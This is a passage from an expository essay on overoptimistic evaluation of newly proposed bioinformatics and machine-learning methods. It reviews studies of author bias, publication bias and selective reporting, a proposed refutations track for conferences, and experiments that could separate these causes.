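The best test of the incentives explanation comes from research on methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) looked for pairs of methods compared at least twice, once by the inventors of the newer method and the other times by people who had invented neither.

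Across 27 papers, 19 pairs of methods were compared both in the paper that introduced the newer method and in later, neutral papers. The newer method won 18 of the 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced it, but only 64.3% of the 77 neutral comparisons. When each experiment within a paper is counted separately, the figures are 83.2% and 61.2%. The same pairs appear in both groups, so the difference can't be due to inventors choosing easier rivals.

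A win rate of 64% also suggests that the newer methods were better on average, though they won less often than their inventors reported. Buchka and colleagues warn that they didn't search the literature systematically, that the person coding the results knew which papers were neutral, and that the comparisons overlap too much for an ordinary confidence interval. The methods also aren't typical of machine learning, but a difference of 30 percentage points is still large.

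Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, surveyed papers that introduced new methods and found that authors often reported their method as better than existing ones and never as worse. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) retested four new methods using a different study's design, and three did worse than in their own papers. Four methods is a very small sample, and the researchers don't assume that anyone rigged the original tests.

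Authors could bias a comparison toward their own method even if they didn't care about publication, because they know that method best. Buchka and colleagues point out that if the new method does badly on one dataset, its inventors will probably look for a bug in the code, but if a rival method does badly, they may just record the score.

Journals and conferences could also badly bias the published record even if every test were fair. Suppose that a hundred teams each invent a method exactly as good as the existing one, and 50 of them win by chance. If only those 50 are published, every published method will win in its own paper, but only about half will win in later comparisons. This bias would still come from what publication rewards, but better conduct by authors wouldn't remove it, because they had already followed every recommendation.

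*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) describes a sign that results are filtered for high scores. In several fields that use machine learning, studies with more data report lower accuracy, although more data shouldn't make a properly trained model worse. Filtering could produce this pattern because scores from small samples vary more, so selecting the high ones inflates them more. Overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a small dataset, could also produce it.

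McGreivy and Hakim tried to measure selective reporting with what they call a natural experiment. They compared the 76 articles whose authors claimed to beat a conventional solver with 60 random articles on physics-informed neural networks, a technique specialists know is slower than conventional solvers. Relative speed was mentioned in 80% of the abstracts in the first group and 8% in the second. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that authors highlight good results and omit bad ones.

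This contrast is misleading, however, because the first group included only articles that compared speeds, while the second group had no such requirement. Only seven of the second group's 60 articles compared speeds anywhere, and five of those seven (71%) did so in the abstract, which isn't far from 80%. It is still informative that so few authors mentioned a known weakness, but a fair comparison would also need a random sample of articles on the faster methods.

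Among 232 randomly chosen abstracts in the area that mentioned good or bad results, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. McGreivy and Hakim attribute this only partly to self-interest. They also think many researchers sincerely want to find uses for machine learning in science and are less interested in reporting where it fails.

Many audits look only for faults that favor the new method, so they can't test whether faults favor it more often than they hurt it. Ritzert, for example, counted baselines that scored below already published results, but not those that scored above them. If many also scored unusually high, the low scores might mostly reflect differences in setup. Mukhtar and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same questions about new models and baselines, and found much less information about how authors had tuned the baselines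 than about how they had tuned the new models.

Incentives explain unequal tuning and selective reporting more convincingly than they explain missing details. Papers commonly omit the model's version, which doesn't make a method look better, and a comparison with random guessing, which would usually make it look good. If incentives explain these omissions too, because nobody rewards including the details, then they could explain the neglect of almost any practice, and it becomes hard to imagine evidence against the explanation.

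### A track for refutations

Journals can publish corrections and retract papers, but the largest machine-learning conferences have no regular way to correct a paper after accepting it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that conferences should review and publish critiques of earlier papers and link them to the originals. They hope this will correct mistakes and give authors more reason to avoid them.

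Conferences probably cannot close the gap between recommended and actual evaluation practice through better reviewing. Reviewers have only a few weeks, and there are many papers to review, with more than 27,000 submitted to NeurIPS in 2025. Reviewers are also unpaid, though good ones may receive free registration. Conferences can reject the papers of careless reviewers but rarely do.

Researchers who find mistakes also have little reason to write them up. Keller Jordan found that a new training algorithm had beaten only a badly tuned version of a popular one. Jordan said the field wouldn't value a paper about this, and described the problem only on Twitter. Another critique appeared in a peer-reviewed online journal, but it has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

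Under the proposal, a critique would have to be rigorous and address a central claim of an influential paper, and the original authors could respond. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote their critique of the sampling method from ICLR 2025 partly as an example of what the track might publish.

Conferences already accept good critiques and have given some of them awards, including a 2021 reassessment of reinforcement-learning research. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such papers still have a harder time in review, because reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticised and occasionally have ties to it. A track for critiques could attract petty, hostile or mistaken submissions. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a team that had to revise its refutation after finding errors in its own experiments. They acknowledge that part of their case relies on anecdotes, so it isn't clear how often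 good critiques go unpublished.

The proposal appeared in NeurIPS's 2025 track for position papers. The conference has since taken a narrower step. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running venue for attempts to repeat published work, is an official track in 2026. Authors must first have their study accepted by a separate journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the study doesn't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. Both successful and failed replications are welcome.

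Repeating an experiment won't expose a weak baseline, but the track also covers whether published claims hold more generally, which leaves some room for papers that test a method against stronger baselines. The conference begins on December 6, 2026, so it is too early to know whether the track will change how authors test their methods.

### Separating the causes

None of these studies changed one possible cause and measured what authors did next, so all five explanations remain untested as causes. The closest attempt was a 2024 trial in which NeurIPS offered authors an AI assistant, but it had no comparison group.

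A conference could fairly easily test whether researchers tune baselines badly because they don't know how to do it well. It could send a short guide on tuning baselines to a random half of the authors who register a paper, then have auditors compare the papers without knowing who received the guide. If both groups tuned their baselines equally badly, lack of knowledge would probably not be the main obstacle. The same design could test whether cost is an obstacle by offering some teams free computing, or whether unclear standards are by giving some teams a specific list of baselines for their task.

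Copying earlier designs is harder to separate from the other causes, because it also saves time and pleases reviewers. One could test its influence by changing the example people copy. If a benchmark's creators released a script that runs five seeds and prints an uncertainty interval, and most later papers then included intervals, habit and convenience would seem to matter more than any wish to hide uncertainty.

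To change incentives, McGreivy and Hakim suggest registered reports, which some other sciences already use. Reviewers judge the plan of an experiment before anyone has run it, and the journal or conference promises to publish the result whatever it is. An author then gains nothing from a badly tuned baseline. If new methods under this system still won 95% of the time in the papers that introduced them, but much less often in neutral ones, the reward for high scores couldn't be the main reason for the difference.
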